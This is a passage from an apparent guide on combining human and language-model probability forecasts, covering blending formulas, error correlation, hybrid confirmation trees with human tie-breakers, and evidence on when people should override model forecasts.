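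The best evidence on the size of the gain comes from *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation* (Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2020), which used SAGE's forecasts on 375 questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, extremising improved the median score from 0.249 to 0.212 but the mean only from 0.321 to 0.319. Scores on the typical question improved a good deal, but scores on the few questions where the crowd was badly wrong got worse and offset nearly all of the gain in the mean. A team should therefore extremise only if its own record shows the need, for example if events to which it gave 70% have happened about 80% of the time.

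It should also check whether the forecasts lean towards yes. In the study of 12 language models described next, the average forecast was 57%, but only 45% of events happened. Extremising would have pushed many of those forecasts further in the wrong direction.

### What combining has achieved in tests

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared combining human and model forecasts by a formula with letting the model combine them. The study used 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament run from October 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast. The researchers then showed the models the human participants' median forecast and asked them to revise, warning them not to ignore the crowd or rely on it too much.

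Showing the models the human median improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. (The paper elsewhere gives the revised scores as 0.13 and 0.14.) But a simple average of the model's original forecast and the human median scored 0.12, better than either model's revised forecast.

The researchers added this comparison after the planned analysis. They also counted three runs on each question as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. They compared the average with the revised forecasts, not with the human median alone, so the result doesn't show that the models added anything to the crowd. It supports keeping the person's number out of the model's prompt and calculating the average separately, although both models are now very old.

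*ForecastGym* (2026) compares blended forecasts with each source alone, using a market price in place of the human median. The average of four models scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). An equal blend scored 0.189, and a blend with 20% weight on the models scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone.

The weight formula shows why. For an equal blend to score 0.189, the average product of the two errors must be about 0.18, which makes their correlation 0.92. The models are the weaker side here, so they should get weight only if the correlation is below 0.90, the market's error divided by theirs. It is slightly above that. The same figures also reproduce the other blend's score of 0.179. An earlier study cited in *ForecastGym* found that a blend could beat both sides, so whether blending helps depends on the models, the crowd and the questions.

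With enough data, software can learn how much weight to give each forecaster on each question. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network on forecasts from 2,240 people and three statistical models. The network weighted each forecast according to who made it, the wording of the question and the time. It scored 0.251 (lower is better), compared with 0.304 for the best conventional formula, which used past accuracy, recent forecasts and extremising.

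That lead may be too large. The researchers assigned questions to the training and test sets regardless of date, and many were near-copies, such as the closing price of the same asset on different days. The network could therefore have learned from questions that resolved after the ones it was tested on. A separate comparison, on questions for which statistical forecasts were available, shows how much the models themselves contributed:

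| Forecasts used | Network not told who made each forecast | Network told |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.303 | 0.297 |
| Models only | 0.319 | 0.318 |
| Both | 0.303 | 0.290 |

Including the models' forecasts improved the result by 0.007, but only when the network could distinguish them from people's forecasts. Even a team too small to train a network should therefore record who made each forecast.

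### When nobody knows how good the model is

The weight formula needs a record of errors, which a team with a new model doesn't have. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when a person who doesn't know how accurate an AI is can still be certain of doing better on average with its forecasts than alone. Their rule takes the part of the AI's forecast that can't be predicted from the person's own, and adds a small multiple of it to the person's forecast.

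If the two sides' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, this always helps, provided that the AI's forecasts have at least some known minimum relationship to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only if

*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here *δ* is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and *γ* is the highest plausible covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If *δ* is 0.10 and half of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, *γ* must be below 0.05. This condition is stricter than *r* < *M*/*H* because it has to hold in the worst case. A team that has scored both the person and the AI on enough questions can use *r* < *M*/*H* instead.

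Byun and Wilder then reported a correlation of 0.963 between the forecasts of human experts and OpenAI's GPT-5 models on 181 ForecastBench questions, and found no gain from combining them. But they also reported a mean squared error of 0.514 for the experts and 0.451 for the AI, whereas answering 50% every time would score 0.25. An expert error that far above 0.25 suggests a problem with the data or the way the researchers coded it, which could also have produced the high correlation. The 0.963 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how similar people's and models' forecasts are.

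Their results on 43 social science experiments look more plausible. The correlation between human and AI predictions of the experiments' effects was only 0.22. When the researchers told the AI to reason as a contrarian, the correlation fell to −0.34. The AI's own error rose by 23%, but the combined prediction's error fell by 4%. Anchoring has the opposite effect on a person, making their own forecast more accurate but less useful in combination. Contrarian prompting was the only approach that made any correlation negative, and it did so only on these experiments, so it isn't a dependable fix.

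### Whether a second model counts as a second opinion

Asking another model costs less than asking another person, but Spiro found an error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which suggests that another model adds little. By the standard formula, averaging three forecasters with that correlation reduces error as much as averaging 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which would be the figure for an unlimited number of such models.

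That is too pessimistic, because shared luck inflates the 0.77. Claude, the best of the three models, scored 0.161. The published scores, biases and correlations imply that averaging its forecasts with Gemini's would have improved the score by 7%, to about 0.150, and that adding GPT-4o would have brought no further improvement. All three models scored far worse than the Metaculus community's 0.084, but they had only the question and a short background text, with no news search.

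A model may also share the errors of the people it is meant to check. Spiro compared how far the models and the Metaculus community overestimated the chance of yes in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of overestimates had a correlation of 0.87, and both groups were too high by 25 percentage points on technology questions. The models may have learned this bias from human writing. However, the correlation rests on only five subject areas, and the technology figure on 16 questions. After ChatGPT's release, the similarity disappeared, and Spiro's low-powered test described earlier did not detect any spread of the models' errors to the human crowd.

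*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared leading models on questions from Metaculus's AI tournament in the second quarter of 2025, and found that the strongest of these newer models still made tightly correlated forecasts. xAI's Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace in the best combination, because it differed most from the others. This agrees with Metaculus's account of why a successful bot included Grok. The paper measured how similar the forecasts were, so its results aren't directly comparable with Spiro's 0.77.

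Even a large group of models can forecast much less accurately than a good human crowd. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market. But in the silicon crowd study, the median of 12 models scored 0.20 and the human median 0.19. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* attributes the difference to the human forecasters being compared, since volunteers who each give a forecast are easier to match than traders who keep correcting one another.

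A second model is most useful for catching mistakes specific to the first, such as a misread deadline or a missed article. If both rely on the same conventional wisdom, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right, and a person or an independent tie-breaker is a better check.

Teams can estimate the value of a second forecaster before any question resolves, because the score of a plain average is always

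average of the two scores − ¼ × mean squared difference between the forecasts

If two models' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, averaging the forecasts gives a Brier score only 0.0025 better than the average of the models' individual scores. If a person's forecasts typically differ from the model's by 30 points, the improvement is 0.0225. The averaged forecast then beats the model alone if the person's own Brier score is less than 0.045 worse than the model's.

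## Sending disagreements to a second person

A formula treats a 40-point gap the same way on every question, regardless of whether the person or the model is right. A tie-breaker might be able to tell which is right. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes a procedure in which a person and a model each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the same arrangement in medicine under the name "displacement".

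### Accuracy and cost

The tree is a majority vote between two people and a model, but the team consults the second person only when the first two votes are split. Let *p* be the share of cases each person gets right and *m* the share the model gets right. If their errors are independent, then

accuracy = *pm* + [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*]*p*

people per case = 1 + *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*

The term in square brackets is the share of cases on which the person and the model disagree. If people are right 70% of the time and the model 80%, both are right on 56% of cases and they disagree on 38%. The tie-breaker gets 70% of those disagreements right, which adds 26.6 points and brings the total to 82.6%. Each case takes 1.38 people on average.

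Three people can use the same procedure, with the third voting only if the first two disagree. Their combined accuracy is *p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*) = 78.4%, and an average of 2 + 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2.42 people vote on each case.

In the advisor set-up, accuracy depends on how the person reacts when the model contradicts them. If they adopt correct opposing advice at a rate *h* and wrong opposing advice at a rate *f*, then

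accuracy = *pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*mh*

*Beyond AI advice*, a later paper from the same research group, puts *h* at 34% and *f* at 20%, which gives 75.4%.

| Method | Accuracy | People per case |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70.0% | 1 |
| Advisor set-up | 75.4% | 1 |
| Three people voting | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Model alone | 80.0% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 82.6% | 1.38 |

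The tree beats the three-person vote whenever the model is more accurate than a person. Replacing one of the three voters with the model matters only when the other two disagree, which happens 42% of the time here. The model is right 10 percentage points more often than the voter it replaces, so overall accuracy rises by 42% of 10, or 4.2 points.

Beating the model alone is harder. The tree departs from the model's answer only when both people oppose it. In this example, they outvote the model correctly in 9.8% of cases and wrongly in 7.2%, so the tree is 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the model. If the model's accuracy rose above about 84.5%, they would outvote it wrongly more often than correctly, and the model alone would be more accurate.

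### Results on six datasets

*The hybrid confirmation tree* tests these predictions on answers people had given in earlier studies. For each case, the researchers took every ordered pair of people and worked out what the tree would have decided from their answers and the model's. They did the same for three-person votes.

| Dataset | Cases | Tree's lead over the human vote, in points | 95% interval |
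|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 10.4 | 8.4 to 12.3 |
| ForecastBench | 422 | 4.5 | 2.8 to 6.3 |
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | 10.4 | 7.9 to 12.8 |
| Skin cancer, ordinary images | 100 | 8.5 | 5.6 to 11.3 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 7.9 | 3.5 to 12.6 |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 3.2 |

The tree beat the human vote in every dataset and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat votes by 15 people. But the model alone beat the tree in every dataset.

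The smallest saving, 28%, was in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. A three-person vote uses at least two people per question, so the tree must have used an average of at least 1.44. The first person and the model therefore disagreed on at least 44% of the questions. A forecasting team that copied the procedure could need a tie-breaker on nearly half of its questions.

The people in that dataset had seen news and charts but no model forecasts. The researchers used only forecasts made at least seven days before the answer was due, so that some uncertainty remained. They used the statistical system that had done best in the competition as the model.

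The ForecastBench data come from 500 members of the public and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 422 cases probably include forecasts on the same question for different dates. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of only 200 questions, many of which asked for forecasts for several dates. Its results include exactly 422 forecasts on questions drawn from data series, such as whether protests in a country would increase or a chess player's rating would rise. A series that has risen after 30 days has often risen after 90 days too, so the dataset contains less evidence than 422 independent questions would, and the interval in the table is probably too narrow.

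The method also favoured the tree over the human vote. The researchers counted a person's forecast as a yes if it was above 50%, and flipped a coin for forecasts of exactly 50%. For the model, they chose whichever cut-off made the tree most accurate. The results held up when they chose the cut-off on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest, so they weren't just due to overfitting. But the researchers never looked for a better cut-off for the people, which might have helped a crowd that leaned towards yes.

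The team can adjust the cut-off at which a model forecast counts as a yes. If missing an event would harm a client far more than a false alarm, the team can count a forecast of 20% as a yes. If the cut-off is so low that every forecast counts as a yes, one person's yes is enough, and if it is so high that none does, both people have to say yes.

### Why the model alone did better

The formulas assume independent errors, but people tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two forecasters agree only as often as chance would predict from their accuracy, and 1 when they always agree. Two people who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of cases by chance. If they agree on 79%, halfway from 58% to 100%, kappa is 0.5.

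If the kappa between the two people is 0.5 and the model's errors are still independent of theirs, both people are wrong on 19.5% of cases instead of 9%, so they outvote a correct model far more often. The tree's accuracy falls from 82.6% to 76.3% and the human vote's from 78.4% to 72.1%, while the model's stays at 80%. The model then ranks first, the tree second and the human vote third, as in all six datasets. A kappa of 0.21 between the two people is enough to remove the tree's lead over the model.

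People agreed with each other more than with the model in five of the six datasets. In the sixth, on rearrest, they agreed slightly more with the model. The median difference in kappa in the other five ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The 0.70 is rough because each person forecast about ten of the 52 questions, so two people who picked their questions at random would have had only about two in common.

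Shared errors also explain why 15 people voting did worse than two people and a model.

A team shouldn't conclude that it can always drop the people. In both forecasting datasets, the researchers picked a model they already knew had done best, which a team can't know in advance. The people also weren't the best forecasters available. Karger and colleagues report that on the ForecastBench questions drawn from data series, the public's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.153, Claude's forecasts scored 0.138, and the superforecasters' median scored 0.118 (lower is better).

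The result may be different with more skilled people. *In search for complementarity* (Berger, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) found that trees made up of high performers could beat both the algorithm and a human-only tree on deepfakes, rearrest and skin tumours, because skilled people disagreed with the algorithm on the right cases. *Confirmation trees*, which introduced the method in 2023, also reports that its trees beat both the experts and the algorithm at diagnosing skin lesions. The newer analysis did not reproduce that result, although its skin-image classifier was trained by the same procedure, so a team can't count on its tree beating its model.

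### The tree compared with giving people advice

Most organisations use the advisor set-up, so the more practical question is whether a tree would do better. *Beyond AI advice* compares the two on ten datasets with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The datasets cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest, but none includes forecasts of public events.

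The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, although the 95% interval included zero in four. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. Weighting each dataset by its number of cases reproduces that figure, but gives more than half of the weight to the rearrest study, whose participants were laypeople. Weighting the datasets equally reduces the gain to about 3.4 points.

The first person and the AI disagreed on about a third of cases. The table shows roughly what happened to the disagreements per 100 cases.

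| Disagreement | Cases | Tie-breaker gets right | Advised person gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 14.9 (71%) | 7.1 (34%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 6.1 (47%) | 10.4 (80%) |
| Total | 34 | 21.0 | 17.5 |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with the AI twice as often when it was right. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, tie-breakers gained more correct answers in those cases than they lost in the others.

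But always following the AI would also have got 21 of the 34 disagreements right, so on average the tie-breakers didn't improve accuracy. They were also much worse than advised people at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the first person had correctly objected, the tie-breaker overruled them 53% of the time, whereas an advised person gave up a correct answer only 20% of the time. If errors were independent, tie-breakers would have been right about equally often in both rows. The gap between 71% and 47% suggests that cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people too.

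If a team keeps a person mainly to catch the model's rare, expensive errors, the tree should improve the team's average accuracy but may let more of those errors through. The first person's objection stays on file, so the team can still report it to the client.

The 34% and 80% are approximate. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to compare the groups to estimate how often people changed their minds. They recorded zero acceptance on cases where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, and on cases where the advised group moved further than the calculation allowed. Both choices may understate how often people accepted the AI's advice. In the colonoscopy study, on the other hand, doctors judged the same videos twice, at least two weeks apart, and would have changed some of their answers even without advice.

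Explanations from the AI did not reliably close the gap. By the paper's count, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who received explanations. But in three of those 11, people saw the explanation without the AI's answer, so they were not really receiving its advice. In the other 13 comparisons, the tree was more accurate in eight, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three.

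### Who should break the tie

The result depends heavily on who breaks the tie. In the five studies where the same people worked with and without AI, the researchers sorted them into low, middle and high performers. The table shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with giving advice to the first person.

| First person | Low-performing tie-breaker | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
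| Low performer | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A team should therefore make its best forecaster the second person. This forecaster would see only the disputed cases, which made up between 20% and 49% of cases in the ten datasets.

The differences in the table are probably too large. The researchers ranked people by their accuracy on the same cases they used to test the tree, so some of the high performers were just lucky. In the deepfake study, for example, each person judged only about ten videos. A forecasting team that picks its tie-breaker based on a short track record should expect a smaller benefit.

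### When advice works better

*Beyond AI advice* explains the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell right from wrong advice from how willing they are to take any advice. Both measures come from *h* and *f*:

discrimination *d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

bias *c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. A *d*′ of zero means people accept wrong advice as often as right advice. A positive *c* means they tend to reject advice, and a negative *c* means they tend to accept it.

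For the rates of 34% and 20%, *d*′ is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63, so people were poor at judging the advice and reluctant to take it. In the earlier example, with people at 70% accuracy and a model at 80%, removing people's reluctance (*c* = 0) without improving their judgement would lead them to adopt 58% of correct opposing advice and 42% of wrong opposing advice. Accuracy would rise from 75.4% to 78.2%. At that level of discrimination, it could reach at most 80.4%, if people accepted nearly all opposing advice. This is only slightly better than the model alone and below the tree's 82.6%.

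To match the tree, an advised person with no bias either way would have to settle 70% of disagreements correctly, which is the tie-breaker's own accuracy. This takes a *d*′ of 1.05. The choice between the two set-ups therefore depends largely on whether people are better at judging the model's answer or at answering the question themselves.

The advisor set-up does better than the tree when people can barely answer the question themselves. In a study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so a tie-breaker was little better than chance. People who saw the AI's answers and knew its accuracy beat the tree by 6 percentage points, because they could do well by following the AI.

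Advice may also work better when its mistakes are easy to spot. A forecaster might have little idea what a currency will be worth in March but notice at once that the model used last year's exchange rate. Many of the AI systems in the ten datasets gave only an answer or a probability, whereas a language model can list its sources and reasoning. The 20% and 34% figures may not apply to a forecaster who spends half an hour checking that sort of detail.

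The signal-detection account correctly predicted which set-up was more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. But the researchers took the accuracies, *h* and *f* from the same data they were predicting, so this shows that the account describes those results well but doesn't show that it would predict a new team's results.

### What changes with real tie-breakers

Both papers simulate the tree by pairing answers that people gave separately, so none of those people knew they were breaking a tie. A real tie-breaker who receives only disputed questions knows they are disputed, and may work harder on them or move their forecasts towards 50%. The team can hide which questions are disputed by also sending some on which the first person and the model agreed. Those extra judgements would also catch some of the mistakes that the first person and the model share.

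The best evidence on real tie-breakers comes from breast screening, where two readers often examine each X-ray and another reader settles their disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 50,000 women at two centres in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers replaced the second reader with an AI and had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 cases. Screening with the AI was no worse than with two human readers, within a 5% margin, and took less work. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some cancers it had correctly flagged, which doctors found only later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

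The savings in the simulations may not carry over to practice. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studies based on past records risk underestimating how many cases need arbitration, and real data on disagreements between people and AI are scarce.

Blind judgement also has a drawback, because the tie-breaker may miss the one fact that the model found. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a compromise in which the readers who made the ordinary decision, including the one who settled disagreements, could not see the AI's output. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had selected for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the image again with the regions flagged by the AI marked on it. A forecasting team could similarly give its tie-breaker the dated documents that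 the first person and the model used, without their probabilities or conclusions. It should first check that the person and the model interpreted the question the same way, because a misreading should be corrected before anyone is asked to break a tie.

### From yes or no to a probability

A forecasting team can't use the tree as it stands, because yes/no answers discard most of the information in a forecast. The tree would treat forecasts of 51% and 95% as agreement, and forecasts of 49% and 51% as disagreement. Its answers also vary in reliability. If each person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the tree's answer is right 90% of the time when the first person and the model agree, 80% when the tie-breaker sides with the model, and 58% when the two people outvote it. Reporting those three probabilities would give a Brier score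 of 0.129, which is better than the 0.144 from reporting the tree's overall accuracy of 82.6% every time.

In one possible extension, the team applies its usual formula when the disagreement gap is below its threshold. When the gap is above the threshold, a tie-breaker records a probability without seeing the first two forecasts, and the final forecast is the median of the three. For yes/no answers, the median is the same as the majority vote, so this reduces to the original tree. Suppose the person forecasts 40% and the model 80%. A tie-breaker at 70% makes the final forecast 70%, one at 90% makes it 80%, and one at 20% makes it 40%. The tie-breaker can move the final forecast anywhere between the first two forecasts, but not outside them.

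This would need fewer tie-breakers than the yes/no version. In the earlier hypothetical team with 100 questions a month, a log-odds threshold of 1.0 flagged about nine.

None of the studies above tested this extension, and there is a good argument against it. The median works well if the large gap comes from a serious mistake. If the model's 80% rests on a misreading and the tie-breaker says 45%, the median is 45%, while the mean of all three forecasts is 55%. But if both original forecasts are reasonable and fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average is better than either, and the median loses that advantage. It will usually equal the tie-breaker's forecast, which is no more accurate than any other single forecast. If the right answer is 60% and the tie-breaker says 75%, the median is 75% and the mean of all three is 65%.

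The median of the three forecasts makes most sense when the team suspects a mistake that its review couldn't identify, and the mean when the review found only a difference in judgement. The median also gives the two people a majority over the model, which is a disadvantage if they share the same errors. A team that tries either rule should keep all three forecasts so it can later score the median, the mean and the model alone on the same questions.

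## Rules for when a person may override the model

A formula or a tie-breaker can still produce a final forecast that leaves out a decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would lower the forecast, but the formula would still give 90%, because broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them.

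Meehl is best known for arguing that formulas usually predict behaviour at least as well as experts do, so he meant the broken leg as an exception. It is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula because a doctor can confirm it, the formula doesn't include it, and everyone agrees how it affects the professor's plans. Most reasons for overruling a forecast fail at least one of these tests. If a colleague says the professor looked tired at lunch, the formula doesn't include that fact either, but nobody knows how much it matters.

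An override also has to be based on something the default forecast doesn't already reflect. Suppose the person's first forecast is 40%, the model's is 80% and the default is their average, 60%. If the person changes the default to 40% because they still disagree with the model, they are counting their opinion twice.

### Why people see too many broken legs

Even someone who is good at recognising decisive facts that the model lacks will mostly raise false alarms if such facts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions involve such a fact. A person spots the fact in nine of the 10, but also wrongly believes they have found one in 5% of the other 990 questions, or about 50. Only 9 of their 59 overrides (15%) are then justified. If a stricter test cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the person still spotted the same nine facts, about 9 of 14 overrides (64%) would be justified.

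People raise false alarms partly because they can explain almost anything. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) studied four British companies in which planners adjusted their software's sales forecasts. The planners had an explanation for every movement in the sales graphs, including random ones. They would say that sales rose before a price increase because customers were stocking up, and that customers hadn't done so the previous year because high interest rates had put them off. A fact is a poor reason to adjust a forecast if it could explain either outcome.

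Some adjustments had little to do with information. Fildes and Goodwin describe tiny changes that seemed intended only to show that the forecaster was doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, then approve later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired.

Showing people that their adjustments make forecasts worse doesn't necessarily stop them. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, cited in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), people kept making adjustments while a screen showed that these were reducing their accuracy and costing them money.

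### When an override improves the expected score

Let *d* be the default forecast, *o* the override and *p* the true chance of the event. Since a forecast's error adds its square to the expected Brier score, the override improves the score only if

(*o* − *p*)² < (*d* − *p*)²

An override helps only if the true probability is closer to it than to the default. For an upward move from default *d* to override *o*, the true probability *p* must exceed the midpoint, (*d* + *o*)/2. Moving from 40% to 70% helps only if *p* is above 55%, whereas moving halfway, to 55%, requires only that *p* be above 47.5%.

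| True chance | Effect of moving from 40% to 70% | Effect of moving from 40% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0900 worse | 0.0225 worse |
| 50% | 0.0300 worse | 0.0075 better |
| 55% | none | 0.0225 better |
| 70% | 0.0900 better | 0.0675 better |

Moving the forecast halfway from 40% to the person's 70% captures three-quarters of the possible gain if the person is right. If the new fact turns out to be irrelevant and the chance is still 40%, moving halfway does a quarter of the damage that moving all the way would.

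How far to move the forecast therefore depends on how often such claims are right. Suppose people claim that a new fact raises the chance from 40% to 70%, and they are right a third of the time. When they are wrong, the chance is still 40%. The best forecast is then the average, 50%, which is a third of the way to 70%. Moving to 70% makes the expected score 0.03 worse than staying at 40%. In this example, a full move improves the expected score only if people are right more than half the time, and a half move improves it if they are right more than a quarter of the time.

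The argument for capping overrides is that a cap limits the damage from bad ones and keeps much of the benefit of moderate good ones. But a cap works very badly in real broken-leg cases, where a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. If the professor's true chance of going out is 2%, a 15-point cap leaves the forecast at 75%, which adds 0.53 to the expected score. Staying at the model's 90% would have added 0.77, and an uncapped override to 5% would have added 0.001. A team that caps overrides therefore needs an exception for decisive facts.

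### What happened when planners adjusted sales forecasts

The most detailed evidence comes from demand planning, where people forecast sales volumes rather than the probability of events. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies: three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) and a retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, and planners could adjust it for things like promotions.

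Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Relatively large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction.

The 2006 working paper gives detailed figures, though those in the published version may differ. Errors are percentages of actual sales.

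| Adjustments | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the mean error. Most of the harm therefore came from a minority of very bad adjustments, which a cap is meant to prevent.

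The contrast between upward and downward adjustments is partly due to how the researchers measured errors. A forecast that is too high can miss by several hundred per cent of actual sales, while one that is too low can't miss by more than 100%. But optimism seems to contribute too. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward ones. At the retailer, the figures were 51% and 21%.

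By the working paper's numbers, a ban on upward adjustments at the manufacturers would have cut the average error by about 9.3 percentage points across all adjusted forecasts, more than double the 3.6 points the planners achieved. Fildes and Goodwin also report the 3.6, but they write that a ban would have raised it to over 20 points. That looks too high, because the working paper's numbers give a gain of 20.3 points only as an average over the downward adjustments.

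The retailer's results look terrible because its planners were often estimating how much stock would be enough in all but the most extreme weeks, rather than forecasting sales. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 to avoid running out. Someone who raises a probability from 40% to 55% because missing the event would have serious consequences is making the same mistake. The forecast should stay at 40%, and the client should weigh those consequences when deciding what to do.

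Large adjustments did best, which seems to be an argument against caps, but they were often the wrong size. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward adjustments went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because making a large change takes courage, so people do it only when they have a very good reason. But Fildes and colleagues also found that the adjusted forecasts became more biased as the adjustments grew, because planners gave too much weight to the news they thought most important.

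In the working paper, the researchers also used later data they had set aside to test what would have happened if the companies had halved every adjustment. The table gives median errors.

| Adjustments | None | Full | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% |
| Retailer, upward | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% |

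At the manufacturers, half an adjustment was better than a full one or none, though the improvement on downward adjustments came from only one of the three companies. At the retailer, halving reduced both the harm from upward adjustments and the benefit of downward ones. The average errors are less reliable. For the manufacturers' downward adjustments, the reported average error is 52.6% with no adjustment, 29.8% with the full adjustment and 49.3% with half. Halving can't produce an average error above 41.2%, the midpoint of the other two, unless the three averages leave out different outliers.

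*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically reduced bias and error for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones. The main justification for overrides is that planners can use relevant information the software lacks, but the paper found only weak evidence that they used it well. Instead, they seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues.

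These planners were also adjusting weak forecasts, which they could improve without any special knowledge. The retailer's software was less accurate than assuming that sales would equal the previous week's, and none of the four companies had tuned its statistical methods properly. A person who overrides one of today's best AI forecasters has fewer obvious mistakes to correct.

### Merchants, judges and weather forecasters

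Overrides have also done badly in other fields, but the exceptions suggest when to allow them. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants who could override a data-driven tool for choosing which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They helped with products whose sales were still growing and hurt with mature ones, possibly because the tool had too little history to judge the newer products well.

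Evidence from courts suggests that it also matters who overrides the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. Giving every judge the same freedom to override would therefore make decisions worse overall, but a complete ban would lose the contribution of the good judges.

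Weather forecasters have a better record, perhaps because they learn the outcome within days. Novak and colleagues (2014) reviewed about two decades of official verification at the US Weather Prediction Center, where forecasters revise the output of computer models. In predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day, the forecasters did 20–40% better than two American models and 5–15% better than the leading European one. When they changed an automated temperature forecast by 8°F or more, they generally improved it a lot. But they did not beat the most skilful guidance available, which combined many model runs and corrected them for known biases.

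The weather results show that the same forecasters can look valuable or unnecessary depending on the model they start from. A team therefore has to compare its overrides with the best available default, and repeat the comparison whenever the model improves.

All these people were overriding statistical tools, not a language model's forecast. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes a study in which language models did not consistently forecast retail sales better than people. The study compared the accuracy of the two, so it doesn't show whether people can tell when to overrule a language model.

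Meehl's formula could not take the broken leg into account, but a team can rerun a language model with the missing news, as it would when reviewing a disagreement. If that corrects the model's forecast, the team can recalculate its default and doesn't need an override. Overrides are for cases that rerunning the model can't fix. For example, the team may not be allowed to share a confidential fact with the model, or the model's forecast may hardly change when it is given important news, as Yuan and colleagues found with small, older models. If the forecast doesn't change, though, the person should also consider that the fact may matter less than they think.

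### The cases for banning overrides and for human discretion

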